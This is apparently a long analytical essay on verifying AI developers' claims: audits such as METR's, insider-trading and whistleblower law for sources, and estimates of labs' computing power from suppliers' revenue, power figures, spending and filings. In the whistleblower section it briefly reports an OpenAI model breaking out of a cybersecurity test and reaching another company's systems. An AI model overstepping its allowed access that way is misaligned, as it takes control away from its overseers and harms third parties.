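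It also doesn't establish how fast progress is. Cotra uses a simple model in which new algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the labour. Doubling the labour would then speed up algorithmic progress by √2, or about 1.4 times, and overall progress by less, since it also depends on training compute. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling overall progress for as long as Anthropic has would take about ten times the labour. Kwa's "more than double" is as consistent with a modest acceleration as with the one METR found.

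### Do audits make outside checks secondary?

The METR case is a good argument for putting audits first. Eleven weeks inside the company produced an answer that calls to chip makers could not have, and some of the claims that matter most for safety are in the rows of the table where outsiders see least. Auditors can also ask for a document when an answer doesn't satisfy them. A funder who had to choose between auditors with real access and people phoning suppliers would usually get more for the money from the auditors.

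The counterargument is that the audited company decides what the auditors see, and can prevent an audit altogether by refusing access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the company's own figures on how it divides its compute, along with a plan to have outside evaluators monitor such numbers. METR then planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is uncomfortably close to Lisa Peterson's fear that Theranos would not invite her back.

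No audit available today can rule out serious deception, by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. An auditor of a dishonest AI developer could be in the same position as a guest Luckin had invited to inspect its order system. There is no sign of this at Anthropic, which let METR publish unwelcome findings, but a method for checking developers also has to work on less honest ones.

For claims about internal models, or about who overruled a test, the audit should come first, and former staff are the only outside source likely to add much. For claims about compute, an outside check can reveal chips missing from the developer's log, which an auditor can't easily detect alone. Suppose a developer shows its auditor a complete-looking log of the kind Dean and Larsen propose, and the jobs in it account for 1 million H100-equivalents. If suppliers' and cloud providers' records add up to 1.3 million,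 the auditor hasn't seen what the other 300,000 were used for.

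## What may lawfully be asked, and by whom

The people who could account for those 300,000 H100-equivalents work for chip makers and cloud providers, and most of them have promised not to discuss customers. If the person asking also trades shares, an answer can make both of them criminally liable. A checker therefore has to work out what she may ask before contacting anyone. Most of the law below is American because the largest developers or their parent companies are American.

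### When an answer becomes inside information

An investor may lawfully know more than other investors do. According to the SEC (2011), clients may pay for an expert's advice and analysis but may not trade on material non-public information that someone obtained by breaking a duty of confidentiality.

According to FindLaw's *SEC Approves New Regulation FD*, information is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important, or if it would significantly change the overall picture. *The Missing Piece of the Mosaic*, a law review note, calls this standard too vague. The failure of a frontier training run would surely meet it. A skipped safety test is harder to classify, since it might matter to shareholders only if it could delay a product or bring a lawsuit, but a careful investor would treat it as material.

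Lawyers call the person who passes on a secret the tipper and the person who receives it the tippee. Justia's *Salman v. United States* (2016) summarises the Supreme Court's rule that a tippee who trades is liable only if the tipper disclosed the information for a personal benefit. Courts can infer a benefit if the tipper received something of value, or gave the information as a gift to a friend or relative who trades. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Insider Trading Law After Salman* (2017) explains that such cases become much harder for the government once the secret has passed through several people.

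The rule comes from a case that was itself a kind of channel check. In 1973 a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had faked many of its assets. Dirks interviewed employees, and some confirmed the story. He also told clients, who sold their shares before the fraud became public. The SEC censured him, but in 1983 the Supreme Court sided with Dirks because the insiders had spoken to expose the fraud and had gained nothing by doing so.

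That reasoning might also help a fund manager whose unpaid source wanted to expose a faked safety test. It would help much less if the manager had paid for the disclosure, since a consulting fee is a personal benefit. European rules have no personal-benefit test, so trading on the same tip could be illegal there.

Investors often defend their research with the "mosaic theory", under which an analyst may combine many pieces of public or immaterial information and trade on her conclusion, even if it would be material. For example, she might learn a data centre's power supply from a planning application, the usual waiting time for chips from a trade fair, and the typical layout of such sites from a retired engineer, then calculate for herself that a developer can't have as much compute as it reports.

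The theory doesn't make it lawful to trade on a leaked secret. Raj Rajaratnam, founder of the hedge fund Galleon, relied on it at his 2011 trial, but the jury heard recordings of his calls with insiders and convicted him on all 14 counts.

### The Flextronics calls

Walter Shimoon was a director at Flextronics, which supplied Apple with camera and battery components. From 2008 he was also a paid consultant for an expert network, Primary Global Research. According to *Technology Company Insider Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2011), he gave revenue figures for OmniVision, one of Flextronics' suppliers, to an employee of a hedge fund, which made more than $750,000 by trading OmniVision's shares. He also told a research consultant, and separately a cooperating witness posing as a client, that Apple's next iPhone would have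 two cameras.

Shimoon knew he was breaking the rules when he gave away the internal name of a secret Apple product. In the same conversation, quoted in Fortune's *At Apple you can get fired for saying K48* (2010), he said that Apple fired people for saying the name. Apple unveiled the product, the iPad, four months later.

The network paid him about $18,000, and the consultant paid him about $27,500. He pleaded guilty in July 2011 to conspiracy and securities fraud. The consultant was very probably John Kinnucan, who ran a research firm in Oregon. The same office's *Oregon-Based Research Consultant John Kinnucan Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2013) reports that Kinnucan had a source at Flextronics and paid one of his sources about $27,500. A judge sentenced him to 51 months in prison. Kinnucan had assured clients that none of his sources worked at public companies, so anyone who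 hires a firm for channel checks needs more than the firm's word about where its information comes from.

By February 2012 the SEC had charged 22 defendants in its investigation of expert networks, over illicit gains of nearly $110 million on shares of 12 technology companies (SEC, 2012).

Shimoon knew secrets about his employer, its customer and its supplier. An engineer at a cloud provider is in a similar position. If he tells an investor that OpenAI has cancelled a large order, she may have to stop trading in the cloud provider and in Nvidia, even though OpenAI's shares aren't yet listed on an exchange.

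### Developers on the stock market

Until summer 2026, only two of the five largest developers, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, were part of listed companies. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, then set its stock market debut for 12 June (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Anthropic followed on 19 November, and OpenAI has filed confidentially to list.

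US law against insider trading also covers unlisted shares, but few people could trade Anthropic's before its IPO, and now almost anyone can. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. At a value of $2 trillion, news that moves the price by 1% changes the total value of the shares by $20 billion, so a leak from inside Anthropic is much more tempting to trade on than it was a year ago.

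Some possible sources now work for Anthropic's shareholders. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) lists Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all sell chips or computing power, among the buyers in a $26 billion private placement alongside the listing. Their shareholdings give their employees another reason to speak well of Anthropic or to say nothing.

Listing also changes what a developer may say in private. Regulation FD, set out in the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, restricts a listed company from giving material information to selected analysts or shareholders before everyone else. If Anthropic now declines to answer an investor's private question about safety, that is weaker evidence that it is hiding something than it would have been before. Regulation FD doesn't cover ordinary conversations with journalists, so a reporter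 might get an answer that a fund manager can't.

### What sources have promised

Most people worth asking have signed a confidentiality agreement, which usually covers anything they learned at work that the employer hasn't published. Trade secret law applies even without an agreement. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to guard. In the US, persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, so the person asking can be liable too. Lying about one's identity to get the secret also counts, but watching a building from a public road doesn't.

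A new training method is plainly a trade secret. The fact that a manager ignored a test result probably isn't, though an ordinary confidentiality agreement would still cover it.

Planting a microphone clearly breaks these rules. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors allege a former engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive meeting room. Anyone who had asked him for such recordings could also face charges. US courts have been more lenient with publishers who received an unlawful recording on a matter of public concern but had no part in making it.

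A non-disparagement agreement goes further than confidentiality because it forbids criticism even when the critic uses only public facts. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong one, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage. Someone bound by such an agreement can praise the company but not criticise it, so a checker should ask all former employees whether they have signed one and whether the company has released them from it.

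### Which reports the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Fraud against shareholders and some related crimes |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report to the SEC | The SEC | Breaches of securities law |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers' employees whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
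| Whistleblower directive (EU), which the AI Act extends to AI | Staff, contractors and others with a work connection | The company or an authority, and the public under certain conditions | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees of AI companies, and contractors in the 2026 version | The government or the company | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law |

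No protection in the table generally covers a source who talks to an investor or a researcher. The EU directive comes closest, because it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent, but a private call with a fund manager is unlikely to count as going public. US trade secret law gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to someone who reveals it to an expert network's client.

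A safety claim can still fall under the securities laws. If a listed developer told shareholders that it tests every model before release and an employee knew this was false, the employee could report it to the SEC as possible fraud. Employers may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report.

SB 53 addresses safety directly but sets a high threshold. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a danger counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A programmer on a product team who sees a falsified test may not be covered. Congress could also weaken the law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that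 would override state AI laws for three years.

The federal bill has a lower threshold. To illustrate the gap it would fill, Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because most laws protecting private-sector staff cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections had not become law by August, and supporters will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in January 2027.

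Even a good law protects an employee only if she can prove why the company punished her. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can tell who is right.

### Who should do the asking

| Checker | Powers | Motives | What it may publish |
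|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Can question managers and pay for research, but can't compel answers | Profit, from a rise or a fall in the shares | Its own analysis, though it often prefers to keep this private |
| Insurer | Can demand answers as a condition of cover, and may cancel a policy if the answers were false | Avoiding claims it hasn't priced | Very little, because clients' answers are confidential |
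| Journalist | Can't compel answers, but many states let reporters protect their sources | A story, and the public interest | Nearly anything true and of public concern, at the risk of a libel suit |
| Research institute | None, unless a developer agrees to give access | Its mission, reputation and funding | Its findings, subject to any access agreement |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and testimony where the law allows, and impose penalties | Its legal duties and political pressure | Often only summaries or formal cases, because it must protect trade secrets |

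The regulator has the best powers and can offer sources the best protection, but it may lack staff or a law that covers the claim. An insurer has an underrated advantage, because a developer that lies on an insurance application may lose its cover, which is more serious than the embarrassment it risks by lying to a journalist. But the public learns little from an insurer beyond the fact that a policy exists.

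A research institute that holds no shares in the companies it studies is usually the best choice for a check meant for the public, because it has no trade to profit from and can publish its findings to everyone at once. It should ban employees from trading before publication and from showing drafts to donors who run hedge funds, since either could get it into trouble. It must also be willing to pass serious allegations to a journalist or regulator, who can do more for the source.

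Investors have a stronger incentive to pay for a large check, as the count at Luckin's shops showed. They should use only observation, public records and questions that involve no secrets.

### What governments could require

A government could make part of the channel check compulsory. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While it applied, the main duty fell on developers, so the government was collecting more self-reports.

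Other proposals would require suppliers to report. Chip sellers would report how many processors they sold, who bought them and where they were delivered. Cloud providers would report their largest customers and how much computing time each one used. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. A government could compare suppliers' reports with developers' own, as a tax office compares a buyer's invoices with a seller's, so a developer that wanted to hide a data centre would need its suppliers to lie as well.

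Suppliers can't easily tell whether a training run crosses a threshold like 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer may spread the run over several providers or use rented chips for something else. They could instead report how many chips a developer rented and for how many hours, and the government could add up the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such oversight could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, so governments would probably keep the reports confidential. An outside checker would benefit only if governments published the totals.

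Whistleblower law gives employees much less protection if their own government is hiding the violation, for example a secret breach of an AI treaty. An employee can't safely report that to his own country's authorities, and giving the information to foreign inspectors could count as espionage. The same paper treats protecting whistleblowers from state suppression as a problem that a treaty has to solve. The programmes it proposes would be narrow in scope and keep reports out of public view. It describes them as relatively simple to set up but of uncertain effectiveness, which would depend on how many people have to know about a violation and how loyal they are.

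Iraq gives some reason for pessimism about staff interviews. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked to interview about 11 people in Baghdad, and that they would talk only at an Iraqi government office or with an official present. Many people took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles, which suggests that frightened people may refuse to talk even when there is nothing to reveal.

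### A lawful interview

A checker can keep most interviews lawful with a routine like the one below. A lawyer should adapt it to the country and to the checker's role, because a journalist may accept some things that an investor must refuse.

1. **Screen the source.** Ask in writing where he works now, where he worked before, which agreements he has signed and whether he owns shares in the companies concerned. Exclude current employees of the developer. Talk to a current employee of a supplier only if the supplier permits it. An investor should also exclude anyone who left a listed company so recently that he may know results it hasn't yet published.

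2. **Explain and warn.** Say who is asking, who is paying and what will happen to the answers. Tell the source not to reveal confidential information and that he may skip any question. Don't promise him legal protection. If he wants to report wrongdoing, suggest that he speak to a lawyer first, and tell him which authority could receive the report.

3. **Keep off forbidden subjects.** These include unpublished revenue, orders, deliveries and launch dates, along with model parameters, code and details of security. Never ask for documents or recordings. "How do companies usually check that a test used the final version of a model?" is a reasonable question for someone who used to run such tests, but "What did your last employer's unpublished test find?" isn't.

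4. **Stop if a secret slips out.** End that line of questions, write down what the source said and call the lawyer before telling anyone else. An investor should stop trading in every company that the secret might affect, including suppliers and customers.

5. **Keep records.** Note the date, the people on the call, any payment, the warnings and the answers. Simpson Thacher's account of investment firms that tracked such calls poorly shows why regulators care about this. Get everyone's consent before recording, because California and several other states require it for confidential conversations. Store names separately from notes and keep only what the law or the work requires, since a court may later order the checker to hand over both.

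## Estimating a developer's computing power from suppliers and cloud providers

A checker can estimate how many chips a developer runs without confidential information, because much of the evidence is in the published accounts of the companies that sell to it. For example, in its detailed September 2026 estimates, Epoch AI traced chips from their makers to the companies that bought them, and then to the developers that use them.

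### From chips sold to chips used

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. It seldom discloses how many it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among types of chip, mostly using executives' comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it estimates about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 and a price of around $30,000 per chip, which works out to 4.2 million chips. Its full model, which varies the price by year, gives 4.3 million.

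Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips over the same period and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 8% too high for Hopper and, at 2.54 million, 15% too low for Blackwell. Blackwell is the fairer test, because Epoch AI had taken Huang's numbers into account when it set its price range for Hopper. An error of 15% is respectable for a calculation from revenue and press reports of prices.

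The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has told investors that the largest cloud providers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them, then compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget even as Meta spent heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. For TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production.

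The last step, from owners to users, is different for each developer.

### Two routes to OpenAI's total

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its electric power capacity over time, as Epoch AI notes. The company gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity like this:

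H100-equivalents = power of the computing equipment in megawatts × H100-equivalents per megawatt.

The power estimate starts from the disclosed 1,900 megawatts (MW) and allows for rounding and other errors, which gives a central figure of about 1,950 MW.

The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt depends on the chips. An H100, with its share of the server and surrounding equipment, draws about 1,453 watts, so one megawatt runs about 688 of them. A Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much arithmetic, so a megawatt of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

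OpenAI hasn't published which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. For the end of 2025, this gives about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell, or 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 MW gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. Including OpenAI's older, less efficient A100 chips lowers the estimate to 1.74 million, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

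Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW covers only the computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it covers whole buildings, including the cooling. In that case, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doubts this partly because 1 million would be surprisingly low. This is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend partly on what Epoch AI already expected to find.

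The second route starts from money:

H100-equivalents = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price of one H100-equivalent for an hour × 8,760 hours).

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a price would give the average number of chips over the year, while the power figure is for the end of December, when OpenAI had many more. So Epoch AI first works out how fast the company was spending by then. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, the two totals imply about $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate by this route is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour:

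$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million.

The two results are only 6% apart, which is encouraging because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. Epoch AI could have the rental price wrong, which would affect only the spending estimate, or it could have misunderstood what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW, which would affect only the power estimate. But some of the closeness is probably luck, since the estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

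The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because both inputs come from OpenAI, and a company that wanted to look bigger could exaggerate both. OpenAI published the power figures, and the press presumably got the spending figures from OpenAI's financial documents.

Leaked accounts make that less likely for the spending figure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. They put the company's costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That is up to $17 billion, in the same range as the reported $16.3 billion. The two figures don't cover quite the same spending, because the payments to Microsoft include its share of OpenAI's revenue and exclude what OpenAI paid Oracle and CoreWeave. Still, auditors have at least examined these costs, while there is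 no known audit of the 1.9 GW figure.

Even with two independent inputs, the check would catch only a large exaggeration. The spending-based estimate has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had 1.3 million and disclosed enough power for 1.74 million, both figures would fall within that interval. Published estimates are also too imprecise for an auditor who suspects that 300,000 H100-equivalents are missing from a developer's log. The auditor would need the cloud providers' own records.

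### The conflict over Anthropic

Capacity and cloud spending lead to different estimates of how Anthropic's computing power compares with OpenAI's. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's computing power in its memo. Yet the memo gives the higher of the two figures. If OpenAI did understate it, the true gap between the two routes is even wider.

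Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo and allows for a large error. Anthropic's chips are a mixture of Nvidia's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which is less efficient. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about 52% of the power, at roughly 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest yields about 977. Together they average 865, so

1,377 MW × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents,

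with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

Amazon's buildings provide some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held around 200,000. If Anthropic had only 42% as much computing power as OpenAI, as the spending ratio implies, its total would be about 730,000. The two campuses would account for 670,000 of that, leaving 60,000 for all the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere, including everything from Google. That is hard to believe, though less so if the Mississippi site serves someone else.

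Anthropic's accounts explain part of the conflict. Its spending was 42% of OpenAI's over the whole of 2025, but the memo was about the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), citing Reuters' report on a draft of the prospectus, puts it at $7.33 billion for the full year. Anthropic therefore spent about $5.0 billion in the second half, more than twice as much as in the first.

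That averages $10 billion a year over those six months. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was about $13 billion a year. If Anthropic was spending around $12 billion a year at the end of 2025, its spending was about half of OpenAI's $24.4 billion, rather than 42%.

Price could explain the rest of the gap. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. To rent those for half the money, it would have to pay a little over a quarter less for each. This is plausible, because Amazon and Google can rent out their own chips without paying Nvidia's profit margin. But OpenAI's spending may have been concentrated late in the year, which would leave some of the gap unexplained.

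Differences in the companies' accounting have the opposite effect. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs Anthropic's models for its own customers, Anthropic pays for the chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models. If the figures treated these chips the same way for both companies, Anthropic's share of spending would be a little lower than they suggest. The price explanation has to account for this difference too, and nobody outside the companies knows the prices.

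### How accurate the leaks were

Before Anthropic's accounts were public, outsiders depended on press reports. They could later check several of those reports against Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

| Anthropic's figure | As reported beforehand | From the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
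| Compute, first quarter of 2026 | About $3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Compute, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion |

The full-year compute costs are from the draft that Reuters saw. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter cost, and subtracting it from the half-year total leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. The early figure for first-quarter revenue is from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives the filed revenue for both quarters and the early figure for the third. The filed third-quarter revenue is from an amended prospectus described in *Anthropic’s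 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

None of the reports was off by much more than a tenth, but growth calculated from them can be off by more. In the early reports, Anthropic's compute costs doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the filed costs rose by only two-thirds. The reports overstated the growth because their first-quarter figure was too low and their second-quarter figure was too high.

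The timing of a leak also matters. The second-quarter figures were company projections made before the quarter ended. The third-quarter revenue figure appeared in the press in mid-October, after the quarter ended, and was accurate to within about 1%.

The $6.8 billion figure for 2025 was less direct than it looks. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending reaches the same total by adding the costs of training models and serving customers. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. This implies that serving customers cost 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. Both parts came from December 2025 projections that Anthropic itself called "optimistic". Their sum was 7% below the actual cost given in the draft prospectus, but that cost was well within Epoch AI's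 range of $5.67 billion to $8.16 billion.

These comparisons show that reporters accurately reported Anthropic's own numbers, but not that an outsider can work the numbers out from suppliers, because nobody had tried to. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's chip sales is a much better test of that. The company hasn't published a chip count or a power figure to compare with the estimate of 1.19 million.

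The prospectus is also self-reported, and its cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

### Why some estimates are tighter than others

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. Dividing the top of each interval by the bottom shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
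|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 1.3 | Its parent company's chip counts |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 2.0 | A rival's memo |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 2.5 | Estimates of Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 2.7 | Estimates of Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |

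The order has little to do with size. It follows how much each developer or its parent has disclosed.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million or so H100-equivalents that Google owned, and takes about 69% of them to be installed and running. That leaves 3.4 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, so DeepMind's share of the whole is

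0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

which makes about 1.6 million.

Google owns an estimated 4.25 to 5.85 million chips, which is a fairly narrow range. The share of those chips that DeepMind uses is less certain, at 32% to 67%, so more calls to contacts at Nvidia or Broadcom would barely improve the estimate of DeepMind's computing power. The people who know the share work at Google, and a checker can't lawfully press them for it.

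Meta has the same problem, because the chips that train its AI models can also be used to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Commentators on an industry podcast guessed in 2025 that this work used 50 to 60% of Meta's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets between 33% and 80% of them, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

An estimate can have a narrow interval even if the developer's claims are false. Epoch AI treats 554,000 of SpaceXAI's H100-equivalents as certain because they rest largely on statements by SpaceX, which owns the developer. If SpaceX had counted chips that didn't work, the estimate would be wrong even though it is the most precise in the table. SpaceX's counts are more trustworthy now that it is publicly listed, though, than when xAI was private.

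### Facts in other companies' filings

Listed companies have to tell investors about customers and contracts that matter a great deal to their business, even if the customer has said nothing in public. The customer usually has little influence over what the company discloses.

Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly OpenAI. The disclosure is one of the few pieces of evidence from a supplier about OpenAI's compute. It supports the idea that OpenAI's share is large, but it doesn't give a number. Companies often mention a customer once it reaches 10% of revenue, but it isn't clear whether Nvidia was applying that rule.

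CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 was more informative, because Epoch AI could use it to put an upper limit on Meta's spending even though the report didn't single Meta out. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year, but it was unclear how much of that capacity was already running. CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion for the quarter, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another, and no more than 10% from anyone else. If the two large customers were Microsoft and OpenAI, as Epoch AI believes, Meta would have paid at most $200 million that quarter, a rate of $800 million a year. That would mean at most about a third of the contracted capacity was in use.

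SpaceX disclosed the most, revealing in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Anthropic's own filing was still sealed at the time, as Augment points out. The payments cover all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and an undisclosed part of the neighbouring Colossus 2.

The number of chips such a payment implies depends heavily on the assumed rental price. At $1.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, which fits OpenAI's spending in 2025, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents, most of what SpaceX had at both sites by mid-2026. But SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, probably equivalent to 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month. That is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, and at that price Anthropic's payment would rent only about 380,000.

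Estimating computing power from spending worked well for OpenAI in 2025 but could be badly wrong for Anthropic in 2026, because Anthropic had to find capacity quickly while rental prices were rising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter alone. Dividing that year's bill by 2025 prices would greatly overestimate the number of chips Anthropic had.

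Future commitments are even less suitable. Anthropic's filing of 26 October listed commitments of up to $567 billion, and the amended version a week later listed $895.4 billion. These are promises to pay over many years, partly for data centres that don't exist yet.

### Looking at the buildings

Satellite images can help clarify dates that filings often leave vague. SpaceX disclosed that it had 1.0 GW of computing capacity on 31 March 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. By the end of 2025, Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 Blackwell chips, and SpaceX was adding another 110,000, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. Epoch AI wanted to know whether any of this second batch was already running on 31 December.

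Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can identify this equipment in an image, look up how much heat each unit can remove, and estimate how many chips the site could cool. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. It therefore gives a 33% chance that any of the second batch was running at the end of December.

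Overhead images of cooling equipment are valuable because neither the developer nor its suppliers have to cooperate. But they show only how much a site could run, since a half-empty building may have as many fans as a full one. Thermal images can help because running machines are warmer than idle ones. Neither kind of image shows who is renting the chips. For example, Colossus 1 looks much the same from above whether SpaceXAI or Anthropic is using it.

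### Chips that the estimates miss or count too early

Chip makers record a sale when they deliver, but the chips may then sit in a warehouse or wait for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, but only 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. The delay can also grow unexpectedly, as in early 2025, when overheating held up many Blackwell systems for months.

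An installed chip may also be idle. Epoch AI counts the chips a developer has available but doesn't estimate how busy they are. Its figures are therefore an upper limit on the work a developer could have done.

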